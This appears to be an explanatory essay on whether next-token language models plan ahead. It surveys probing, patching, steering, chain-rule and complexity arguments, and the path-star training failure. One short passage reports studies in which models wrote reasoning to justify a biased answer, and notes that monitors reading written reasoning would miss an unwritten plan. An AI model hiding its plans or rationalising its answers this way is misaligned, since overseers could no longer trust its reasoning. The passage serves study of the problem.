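# Can a model that predicts the next token plan toward a distant end?

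## How a language model writes, and what would count as planning

A user asks a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for a sentence of exactly ten words that ends in "apple". The model might return "After lunch the tired old gardener quietly ate an apple." This sentence meets the request, but it is less obvious how the model produced it, because a language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot change a token it has already written.

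Suppose a model is asked for a ten-word sentence ending in "apple" and has written "After lunch the tired old gardener quietly". Both "ate" and "drove" would be fluent as the eighth word, but "drove his" would leave room for only one more word, and "drove his apple" makes no sense. The ninth word also restricts the ending, since "an" is right only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. The length and the last word are *end constraints*, conditions that nobody can check until the text is complete, but earlier words determine whether the sentence can meet them. A program that only picked a fluent next word would often reach a point where no sensible ending could satisfy both constraints.

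Neither a good result nor the fact that a model predicts one token at a time is enough to show whether it planned or succeeded by luck or imitation. There are three separate claims to test: that the output reaches the requested end, that someone could read that end off the model's internal calculations halfway through the sentence, and that those calculations cause the words leading there. A model can print the right ending when nobody could have read it in advance, and in some experiments the ending was readable in advance but that information had no detectable effect on the output.

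### The generation loop

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. These do not line up neatly with words: Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, note that the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, where Gemma-3 uses two. The software turns each token into a list of numbers. The network, a *transformer*, processes the whole prompt at once and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula converts those scores into the *next-token distribution*, the probability of each possible next token given the text so far:

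$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens.

The software then draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, a course page from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, divides each round into attending to the earlier tokens, calculating the probabilities, selecting a token, and checking whether to continue. The loop ends when the selected token is the *end-of-sequence token*, a special token that closes the output, so the model can end its output through next-token prediction. The loop also ends when the text reaches a length limit or a stop pattern that the operator set.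 For the gardener's sentence, the model has to give "apple" a high probability in tenth place, and then do the same for the end-of-sequence token soon afterwards.

Software outside the network draws the next token. It can pick "drove" even when "ate" had most of the probability, and the network then has to continue from "drove". Any plan inside the model has to work despite such draws. Operators can also add a search procedure such as beam search, in which the software extends several candidate texts, typically five to ten, and returns the one with the highest overall probability. This is a kind of looking ahead, but the surrounding software does it, so it provides little evidence about whether the network plans.

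### What passes from one round to the next

Much more than the printed text stays available to the model from one round to the next. At every token position, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called the *hidden state*. The running sum of these computations across layers is the *residual stream*. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that Ma and Rui studied, has 64 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers each. The token it prints at each position is a single choice from a vocabulary of 151,936, so it captures very little of the computation behind it.

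*Attention* is the part of the network that lets the computation at one position use the states at earlier positions. It runs in one direction only, so a state cannot depend on later tokens. Raschka, who writes about how these models work, points out that the network produces next-token scores at every position, but generation uses only the scores at the last one. The software stores the intermediate results from earlier positions in the key-value cache and reuses them in later rounds.

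So while processing the last token of the request, the network could form a state that encodes the plan "end on apple", and every later position could read from it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in one model, Gemma2 9B, when it wrote rhymed couplets. Two of its attention heads (the units that read from earlier positions) attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second.

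The hidden states that a model carries forward are results it has already calculated from the text by fixed arithmetic. Deleting the cache and running the network over the same text again produces the same states, apart from rounding. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that the states of a deterministic model hold no information that was absent from the input, and that the question to study is how the model organizes and uses what was there. Having the states already calculated still helps, just as it helps to have an equation's solution worked out even though the equation determines it.

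One objection in principle is Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 argument that a system taking constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Maar and colleagues grant that this argument bears on hidden planning, but answer that models could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak, although people are generally poor planners. That seems right for the cases here, since getting a sentence to end on "apple" is not a hard search problem. The time limit also applies to each token separately, and the stored states let later tokens build on the network's earlier work.

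### Decodable, or causal?

Researchers divide planning toward a word into two parts. *Forward planning* means forming an internal representation of a later word or property that causes the model to produce it. *Backward planning* means using that representation to choose the earlier words that lead to it. In the gardener's sentence, forward planning would be a state, present well before the tenth word, that causes the model to write "apple" there. Backward planning would be the same state making the model more likely to write "ate" as the eighth word and "an" as the ninth.

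Researchers disagree about how much evidence the word "planning" requires. Under the weaker standard, a model plans if someone can decode a future word from its hidden states. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) applies this standard to two models, a Llama and a Qwen, on a random generation task. The models' internal vectors accounted for part of the variance in later tokens, which the paper treats as evidence of planning. The share fell steeply for tokens further ahead. It rose as text accumulated, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1.0 for Qwen, which the paper interprets as the models holding more firmly to a plan. The rise may have a simpler explanation, since a sequence that has settled into a pattern is easy to predict whether or not the model is planning.

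Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject the weaker standard and give a strong counterexample. In it, a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A simple predictor trained on the model's hidden states could probably predict many of the later numbers. But the model doesn't need to represent 10 to print 4, because it only has to add two to the previous number.

They require two things instead. First, given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept that causes it to output that token or concept at position $n+k$, with $k$ greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between. Second, the representation must cause the model to output a context that *licenses* the planned word, meaning preceding text that the word fits. Their second example shows why the first condition is not enough. A model reads "The capital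 of Texas" and continues "is Austin". It may already have an "Austin" representation at "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later, which would satisfy the first condition. But the word in between is "is", which can be predicted without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the "Austin" representation helped to produce "is", there was no backward planning. By contrast, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming.

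Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case in which decoding had been taken as evidence of planning. Dong and colleagues had reported in 2025 that hidden states at the end of a prompt predict features of the response, such as which character a story will introduce. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence with a new animal in it. They then trained small networks to predict, from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which of the four most common animals the model would pick. On Llama-3 8B, the predictors reached F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7, where random guessing would give at most about 0.25. To test whether these states caused the choice, they replaced the states at that last token, in all layers, with states from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The substitute animal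 appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

The result weakens the inference from decoding to planning. It does not fully rule out that something had determined the animal in advance, because the rest of the prompt was unchanged and later positions could still read from it. Hanna and Ameisen concede that several features might matter together. They also point out that "small, curious" could describe almost anything, so the words before "fox" did not set it up.

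Other groups use slightly different causal tests. Ma and Rui distinguish a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can decode the later word much better than from other positions, from a "causally active planning site", where swapping the state redirects the output. This second test establishes only forward planning, because it measures the effect on the final word and not on the words leading up to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test those earlier words too in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They require an internal component that points to a future token. Suppressing it must change the very next token, change at least one token on the way to the future token, and remove the future token from the output. If suppression works only just before the target, they call the behaviour *improvisation*.

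Their test still counts any change in the words along the way, but a sentence that has become incoherent will lose its ending too. Maar and colleagues come closer to what Hanna and Ameisen want, because they define planning as successful only if the words in between make the goal word more likely.

Only the strict standard is much use for the apple request, because the request itself contains the word "apple". A predictor that finds the word in the hidden states is therefore little evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, "can't say", since the model may just be attending to a word in its prompt. A researcher would have to show that the stored "apple" influences the words "ate an". The strict standard is hard to apply, though, because most contexts allow many words, and Hanna and Ameisen admit that their second condition is harder to quantify than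 their first.

### Four research tools

A *probe* is a simple predictor, often a single linear formula, that researchers train to read a property off hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information in usable form. To measure how much information about later tokens is there by default, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell with every step, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess from token frequencies. A probe that succeeds at that distance on some special task is therefore using information particular to that task.

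A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found, or that the probe needed the hidden states to find it. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what type of event was coming: a change within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. The probes did better than a guess from overall frequencies at least four events ahead. But they had a clear advantage over the study's two main predictors that saw only the text so far for just the next event. An attentive reader might match much of the probes' success at predicting later events. Sion found a similar problem while testing whether models represent the path they do not choose, because a decoder could name that path by identifying the chosen one and eliminating it.

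A failed probe does not prove that a model lacks a representation. Sion's best-controlled test scored 0.521, where chance was 0.5, but Sion does not conclude that the representation is absent, because the test used only one probe at one place in the network.

*Activation patching* tests whether a hidden state can affect the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different outputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the second output shifts toward the first. If it does, something in that state can influence the output. Good experiments also patch in controls, such as a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence, to rule out the possibility that any disruption would cause the same shift. A patch with no effect is harder to interpret, because other positions may carry the same information. Even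 a successful patch doesn't show that the model uses the state in normal generation. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the states they patched may influence the output only when someone inserts them. Still, patching can distinguish cases that probes cannot. In their rhyming tests, probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break in several large models, but patching there had a clear effect in only one.

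*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state to push the output toward some property. Maar and colleagues take the average state over prompts that lead to one outcome, subtract the average over prompts that lead to another, multiply the difference by 1.5, and add it at a single token. Steering at one early token can affect a much later word only if the network carries the effect forward, whereas steering at every step may just favour certain words as they come up. Jung and colleagues steered at every step. In their OLMo model, this shifted the share of events that changed relations between characters, in both directions at high strengths. In a pilot with Gemma, it gave no comparable control, although Gemma's events were the easiest to decode.

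Intervening too strongly on a model can break its text. Nainani and colleagues describe a coding task in which suppressing the future word "for" left a fragment of invalid code. The case formally met their criteria because the word disappeared and the tokens before it changed. But broken output is poor evidence of a lost plan, and they exclude such cases from their counts.

Hidden states are hard to interpret directly because each number in them helps represent many unrelated things. A *feature* is an interpretable component of the model's activity, which researchers extract with an auxiliary network. Hanna and Ameisen use *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that works on one position at a time) while keeping most of their units at zero on any given input. Each unit then tends to respond to one concept, so it can serve as a feature.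 Researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. They can also set the "accountant" feature to zero, or to five times its usual value, and see how this affects the model's prediction of "an".

Features give the most detailed picture of the four, but that picture depends on assumptions. The labels depend on human judgement, and the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. *Feature circuits*, the diagrams researchers draw to show how one feature affects another, treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

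### Plans in hidden states and plans on the page

All four tools are for finding *implicit* plans, which exist only in hidden states. Maar and colleagues call a plan *explicit* when the model writes it out. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model can draft the gardener's sentence there, count eleven words, and cut one. All ten words are then in its context, and it only has to copy them into the final answer. A correct answer produced this way gives us almost no evidence about hidden planning. This is one reason to switch the reasoning off in experiments, as Jung and colleagues did with the two of their models that had a reasoning mode.

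Hidden reasoning still matters when a model writes its reasoning out. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt biased models toward a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues take this as a sign of implicit planning, in which the model has the answer first and writes steps to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen consider this a safety matter because people who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning would miss a plan that it never writes down.

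## Why a next-token distribution can aim at a distant end

Although a language model outputs only a next-token distribution, probability theory allows it to look more than one token ahead. For any way of writing whole texts, including planning each text backward from its last word, there are next-token distributions that reproduce it exactly, though calculating them is hard.

### The chain rule

Suppose an author picks the last word of a sentence first, works backward to the beginning, and shows readers only the finished sentence. The author's habits give every possible sentence a probability. The probability that "an" follows "She ate" is then the total probability of all sentences that begin "She ate an", divided by the total for all sentences that begin "She ate". The same calculation gives the probability of every next word after any opening. A program that drew one token at a time from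 these distributions would produce each sentence exactly as often as the author does, even though it writes from first word to last.

This works because of the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text of $n$ tokens into a product:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the first $i$ tokens divided by the probability of the first $i-1$. Multiplying the factors cancels everything except the probability of the whole text. The mathematical text *Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same product by splitting off the last token and repeating the step on what remains. The final token $x_n$ is the end-of-sequence token, so the product includes the probability that the text stops there.

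Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that distributions over whole texts correspond one-to-one with sets of next-token distributions, as long as every text up to some maximum length has a nonzero probability. Outputting a next-token distribution therefore doesn't rule out any plan.

A next-token distribution that aims at a distant end does not show that the model has a plan. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that is just an enormous lookup table, which stores the right next-token probabilities for every possible opening. The table could perfectly imitate an author who writes backward from the ending, without calculating anything about the future. But its size grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a real model has to calculate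 most of what the table would store.

### Conditioning on the ending

Let $E$ be the event that the finished text meets an end constraint, such as ending in "apple". Let $w$ be a candidate for the next word. (Whole words keep the example readable, and tokens work the same way.) By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of $w$ among texts that meet the constraint is the chance that $w$ comes next and the text also meets the constraint, divided by the chance that the text meets it at all:

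$$P(w \mid \text{prefix}, E) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{prefix}) \times P(E \mid \text{prefix}, w)}{P(E \mid \text{prefix})}$$

$P(w \mid \text{prefix})$ is how likely the word would be if nobody had asked for a particular ending. $P(E \mid \text{prefix}, w)$ is the *success probability* after that word, the chance that a text continued from there in the ordinary way will meet the constraint. The denominator is the success probability before the word, which is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next word, weighted by how likely each word is.

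Here is an invented example. A sentence begins "She ate", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Chance of then ending in "apple" | Product | Probability given the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| lunch | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| an | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.81 |

The products add up to 0.062, so an ordinary sentence with this opening ends in "apple" about 6 percent of the time. Dividing each product by 0.062 gives the last column, where "an", previously the least likely word, is the most likely.

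A writer who only avoided dead ends would rule out "lunch" and choose "her" 86 percent of the time and "an" 14 percent. If the writer then carried on in the ordinary way, the sentence would end in "apple" only about 9 percent of the time. To do better, the writer has to know how likely each word is to lead to "apple", not just whether it could.

If a writer applies the formula at every word, the sentence always meets the constraint, because any word that makes success impossible gets a probability of zero. The finished sentences also keep their relative frequencies. If "She ate an apple" is ten times as common as "She ate her sister's apple" in ordinary writing, it is also ten times as common in sentences written with the formula.

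The formula also shows how strongly a planned ending should affect an earlier word. Choosing "an" raises the success probability from 0.062 to 0.5, so the planned ending makes "an" about eight times as likely. The words that the formula makes more likely are exactly those that Maar and colleagues count as successful backward planning.

In practice the request is part of the prompt, so a model that followed it perfectly would output the left-hand side of the formula directly. Any internal process that produced the right probabilities would satisfy the formula, so the model's hidden states would not need to contain a separate number for the success probability.

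### Why the success probability is hard to calculate

One run of the network gives the ordinary probability of "an", but the success probability depends on every way the sentence could continue, so calculating it is the planning problem. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses almost the same example, the probability that a sequence of a given length ends in the word "love". If tokens were independent of each other, one run of the network would be enough. In a language model each token depends on all the earlier ones, so an exact answer requires a sum over roughly $V^T$ sequences, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the length. With Qwen3-32B's vocabulary, there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token sequences.

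An estimate takes much less computation. We could have the model finish the sentence a few hundred times after "an" and a few hundred times after "her", and count how many end in "apple". That would easily distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.02. Some decoding methods estimate the success probability outside the network. A network that plans has to compute something equivalent internally, without writing out the continuations.

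### The same formula in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn rewards, the Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best choice that can follow. For a language model, an action is a token. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains the *soft* Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The log-sum-exp takes every continuation into account but gives more weight to the better ones.

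Blondel and colleagues arrive at this equation from the chain rule. They compare ordinary language models with *energy-based models*, which give each complete response a single score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. An energy-based model judges a text as a whole, so it takes the ending into account by design. Suppose its score is a sum of rewards $r$, one for each token. (If only the complete text earns a reward, the last token can carry all of it.) A next-token model produces exactly the same texts if its scores are

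$$q(s, w) = r(s, w) + V(s, w), \qquad V(s, w) = \log \sum_{w'} e^{\,q(s w,\, w')}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, including the prompt, and $sw$ is that text with $w$ added. The scores $q$ go into the softmax. $V$ is the value of everything that could come after $w$, and is zero when $w$ is the end-of-sequence token. A token's score therefore combines how well it fits the text so far with the value of what could follow it.

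The conditioning formula is the special case in which each token's reward is the logarithm of its ordinary probability, and a final reward is added at the end of the text, zero if the text meets the constraint and minus infinity if it does not. $V$ is then the logarithm of the success probability. In the example, "an" has a reward of −2.30 and a value of −0.69, for a total of −3.00 (summed before rounding). "Her" has a higher reward, −0.51, but its value is so much lower, at −3.91, that its total is only −4.42.

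Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model can look ahead if it can learn $q$. This condition is demanding. Turning next-token scores into rewards takes work proportional to $V \times T$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, but turning rewards into next-token scores takes work proportional to $V^T$. Their exact equivalence also assumes that $q$ can be any function, as if its values were stored in a gigantic table. They acknowledge that a real network has to estimate the value of all possible futures with an architecture that has access only to the past.

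They also tested the equivalence on artificial languages small enough to compute the whole sum. A transformer given only earlier tokens and an energy-based transformer given the entire text reached the same minimum error. This confirms the mathematics, but it is little evidence about texts of realistic length, where nobody can compute the sum. It also leaves open whether ordinary training gives a large model good estimates of $V$.

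### Constraints that no efficient model can follow exactly

For some constraints, no efficient next-token model can get the probabilities right. Lin and colleagues prove this with logical formulas. A formula such as "(A or not-B or C) and (A or not-D)" is *satisfiable* if some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that finds a working choice for every satisfiable formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

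Suppose each text is a formula followed by values that satisfy it, written as ones and zeros. For the formula above, 1101 would be a correct ending. Anyone can check a complete text quickly. But a model that has read only the formula must predict the first digit, and it should give "1" a positive probability only if some correct answer begins with 1.

For any formula F, we can build a new one, "X is false, or F is true", where X is a new variable that comes first. The new formula always has a solution, because X can be false. It has a solution beginning with 1 only if F is satisfiable. So a model with the right next-digit probabilities could tell in a single step whether any formula is satisfiable.

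Lin and colleagues conclude that a standard next-token model can have these probabilities for all lengths only if its size or running time grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof depends on a widely held assumption, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, about how hard such problems are. More training data does not help, and they show that in some cases it is infeasible even to approximate the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor.

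*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) has a theorem that applies directly to the conditioning formula. If P ≠ NP, then even when a next-token model is efficient and a constraint is quick to check, there is sometimes no efficient next-token model that can produce exactly those texts the first model could write that meet the constraint.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its prime factors. A program can easily produce such documents by picking two primes first and multiplying them, but a next-token model has to write the product before the factors. If the model could always continue "The prime factors of m are" correctly, it could factor large numbers, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

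Lin and colleagues use the same trick to get around this limit. If a model can first write symbols hidden from readers, it can write the answer there and then a problem that fits it. They prove that this makes next-token models much more powerful, and that hidden symbols at the end of the text add nothing. Written reasoning before an answer gives a model similar space to work, but it would still have to find the solution to a question that someone else has set.

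The theorems are about the worst case. They show that some models and some constraints are intractable, and a language model could in principle assign probabilities so strange that even its chance of ending on a given word would be infeasible to calculate. Lin and colleagues think the limits matter for real language too, for example when a text has to be logically coherent. But a rough estimate is enough for "apple", and ordinary English gives plenty of clues about which words lead to it. Suppose the writer in the example estimated the success probability after "an" at 0.25, half the true value, and the one after "her" at 0.04, twice the true value. "An" would still come out slightly ahead, at 51 percent.

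### Constant computation per token

These results support Kambhampati and colleagues' objection that constant time per token rules out principled reasoning. A model spends about as much computation on the next token for an impossible puzzle as for an easy one. The time is not strictly constant, since attention processes more tokens as the text grows, but it does not depend on how hard the problem is. If finding the right next token needs a long search, the model cannot extend the search before it must output a token.

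One reply is that the model can write more tokens. According to *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), transformers can express more when they write out enough intermediate steps, though the paper cites Lin and colleagues' result as a remaining limit. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) proposes adding special tokens after each word solely to give the model more time to calculate. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that a language model can carry out any computation if its inputs and outputs can be arbitrarily long and the software keeps feeding its output back in.

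*Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (2024) answers that each token still gets a finite amount of computation, and that written reasoning happens outside the network, although the ability to reason should be part of it. This description is fair, but the general claim still fails because the total computation grows with the number of tokens.

The objection is stronger against hidden planning, which is the main concern here. A model that can't write anything before its answer must choose the next word using only its layers and the states it has stored from earlier tokens. It would be surprising if such a model could read a 200-digit number and begin its prime factors correctly. But to write "an" after "She ate", it only needs to connect "apple" with the article that goes before it, a common pattern in its training data.

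Much of the disagreement is about what "principled" requires. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues accept that language models are useful for suggesting candidate plans, but want separate programs to verify them. Their standard is guaranteed correctness. A model can fail that standard and still have mostly good internal estimates of which words lead to the ending. Those estimates would be enough for planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, if they cause the model's choice of words.

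### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, objects that errors multiply. Suppose that each token has a 1 percent chance of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers. Then the chance that a text of 500 tokens stays inside it is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

According to this argument, a model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step would almost never reach a distant goal. *Why Energy-Based Models?*, a draft essay by Miranda (2026), traces the criticism to the way these models split a text into one prediction per token. Miranda also explains that the split makes probabilities easier to normalize, because a next-token model has to make them add up to one only over a single vocabulary at each step, while a model that scores whole texts has to do so over every possible text.

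The chain rule introduces no error, since the product is exact when the next-token distributions are exact. The problem arises only if those distributions are wrong, and the figure of 0.007 also depends on assuming that errors are independent and that the model can never repair one.

Neither is likely to hold in general. Errors may cluster in difficult texts. In the extreme case, one text in a hundred is wrong at every token and the others are perfect. The average error rate is still 1 percent per token, but 99 percent of the texts contain no error.

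The result changes even more if the text can get back on course after an error. Suppose that at each token, a text on course has a 1 percent chance of going off course, and a text off course has a 20 percent chance of getting back. The share of texts that are off course eventually settles at $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20)$, or about 5 percent, however long the texts become. These numbers are invented, but they show that the recovery rate matters as much as the error rate. In the apple example, "her" is a poor choice that lowers the chance of success from 0.062 to 0.02, yet a writer who keeps the ending in mind can still reach it with "her sister's apple".

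Blondel and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model can drift from the ideal, but it doesn't rule out the exponential decline in LeCun's calculation. If a model's scores are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap between its distribution over texts of up to $T$ tokens and the ideal one is at most $2T\varepsilon$, so it grows at most in proportion to length. They measure this gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses logarithms of probabilities, and steady growth on a logarithmic scale is compatible with probabilities that shrink exponentially. The bound guarantees that long texts stay close to the ideal only if the errors in the scores are very small. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 over 500 tokens, for example, no score could be off by more than 0.0001.

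So the objection depends on how much a constraint allows a writer to repair. Someone who has to end on "apple" can usually add a few words to get back to it if there is no limit on length. If the text must be exactly ten words long, every wasted word leaves less room for repair, and an eleventh word makes repair impossible.

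## What training on the next token rewards

A language model could in principle aim at a distant end, but it has to learn how. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a model reads existing texts and predicts each token from the ones before it. The *loss* on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, with no term for how the text ends. The training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

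A model can still learn from this loss to prepare for later words, in two ways. First, people choose words with later words in mind. An author who writes "She ate an apple" uses "an" because "apple" is coming, so a model that anticipates "apple" will have a lower loss on "an" itself.

The other way works through attention. To predict "apple", the model uses hidden states that it computed earlier, at "She" and "ate". If the prediction is poor, the *gradient* (the calculation of how each weight should change to reduce the loss) runs back through attention into those earlier computations. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss on its prediction at position $j$. The weights are the same at every position, so the full gradient adds up the effects of all of them:

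$$\nabla L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the model's prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ so that later predictions improve.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests how much the later terms matter. Hidden states often contain information about later tokens, and the paper proposes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. In *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the present prediction also happens to help with later ones.

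To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models with the $j > i$ terms removed, which they call *myopic* training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but errors at later positions no longer affect how it learns to compute them. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that should reward pre-caching heavily. A small network reads a series of random numbers $x_n$. At each position, it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers with probability $p$, and otherwise repeat the current number. A two-layer network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, but it can easily calculate one at each position and store it for later positions, even though the current output never depends on it.

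The networks with ordinary training learned to store the sines, and linear probes could recover them from the hidden states. At $p = 0.3$, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. Even at $p = 0.01$, when the network never uses about 90 percent of the sines, the ordinary network's loss was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10. So a loss on single positions can teach a network to compute values that are useful only at later positions.

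The effect was much smaller on ordinary English text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on short web passages. Removing the later gradients raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that could not use earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, because all its computation went toward predicting the next token. It did worse further into the text.

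They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another network to predict only the next token, using earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

In the Pythia family of models, the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest that Wu and colleagues tested. They conclude that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. This is suggestive, but the models had already had ordinary pretraining before the myopic training began, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to retrain a larger model. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not measure preparation over hundreds of tokens.

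A small myopia gap is not evidence against planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. If the state at "ate" represents "apple", that helps the model predict "an", the next token. Myopic training could teach a model to do this, and Wu and colleagues would count it as breadcrumbs. Pre-caching also doesn't have to involve a planned word, since the network in Wu and colleagues' number task stored only sines.

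### A task that next-token training fails

LeCun's objection about compounding errors assumes that a model has learned good next-token probabilities and then makes errors while writing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe an earlier failure, during training. They designed what they consider a minimal task that requires looking ahead.

The task uses a *path-star graph*, in which several separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with two paths:

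- Edges: 9→4, 7→5, 2→9, 1→8, 7→2, 5→1
- Start: 7
- Goal: 4
- Answer: 7, 2, 9, 4

The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 2 or to 5. Both look the same from the start, but tracing back from the goal shows that 2 is correct, because only 9 leads to 4 and only 2 leads to 9.

Language models normally train with *teacher forcing*: they predict each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than from their own predictions. When the model predicts 9, it already has the correct "7, 2" as input and only needs to find the edge that starts at 2. The same lookup works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

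The lookup cannot find the first step, because several edges start at 7. Once the model has learned the lookup, only this part of the answer could still train it to trace back from the goal, and it gives very little guidance. Tracing back takes several operations in a row, and a mistake in any one of them leads to an arbitrary node. If a model had ten candidates for each of four operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations would reduce the loss, and getting three operations right would be no better than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from such feedback takes time exponential in the number of operations.

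Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of model on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which uses a different architecture. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, so with two paths they were right about half the time. To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random first step. For most graph shapes, the models nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

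Training the models to write the path backward from the goal solved the problem, because every step was then a simple lookup. Another remedy, *teacherless* training, shows the model meaningless placeholder tokens instead of the correct earlier part of the answer, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. Models trained this way failed on most graphs but solved some of the easier ones. In the example that Bachmann and Nagarajan examined closely, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it was working backward.

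Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, though they did not test it, that the same thing happens with fiction. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, the author has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained to predict the text in order could learn to produce a plausible resolution from what precedes it without learning to plan the backstory. Unlike the path-star graph, though, ordinary text usually gives partial clues to what is coming through its topic and grammar, and a model can lower its loss by using only some of them.

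### Why the first step is hard to learn

According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the path-star result served as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn any task. Frydenlund disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs with only nine nodes, but several small changes made the task learnable with standard next-token training.

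One change hid some of the correct answer tokens during training or replaced them with random ones. If a model has to predict the third node without seeing the second, it must trace part of the path back from the goal. This is an easier version of what the first step requires, so the model can learn the procedure in stages. Frydenlund concludes that this breakdown into easier tasks is what matters, and that the shortcut is not the only obstacle.

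The order of the edges mattered too. Models could learn the original task when each path's edges appeared in sequence, even with edges from other paths mixed in. When the order is fully random, the model has to handle connected edges that appear in either order, although attention can only look back. Frydenlund's remedies still had limited success, working less well as the paths became longer or more numerous.

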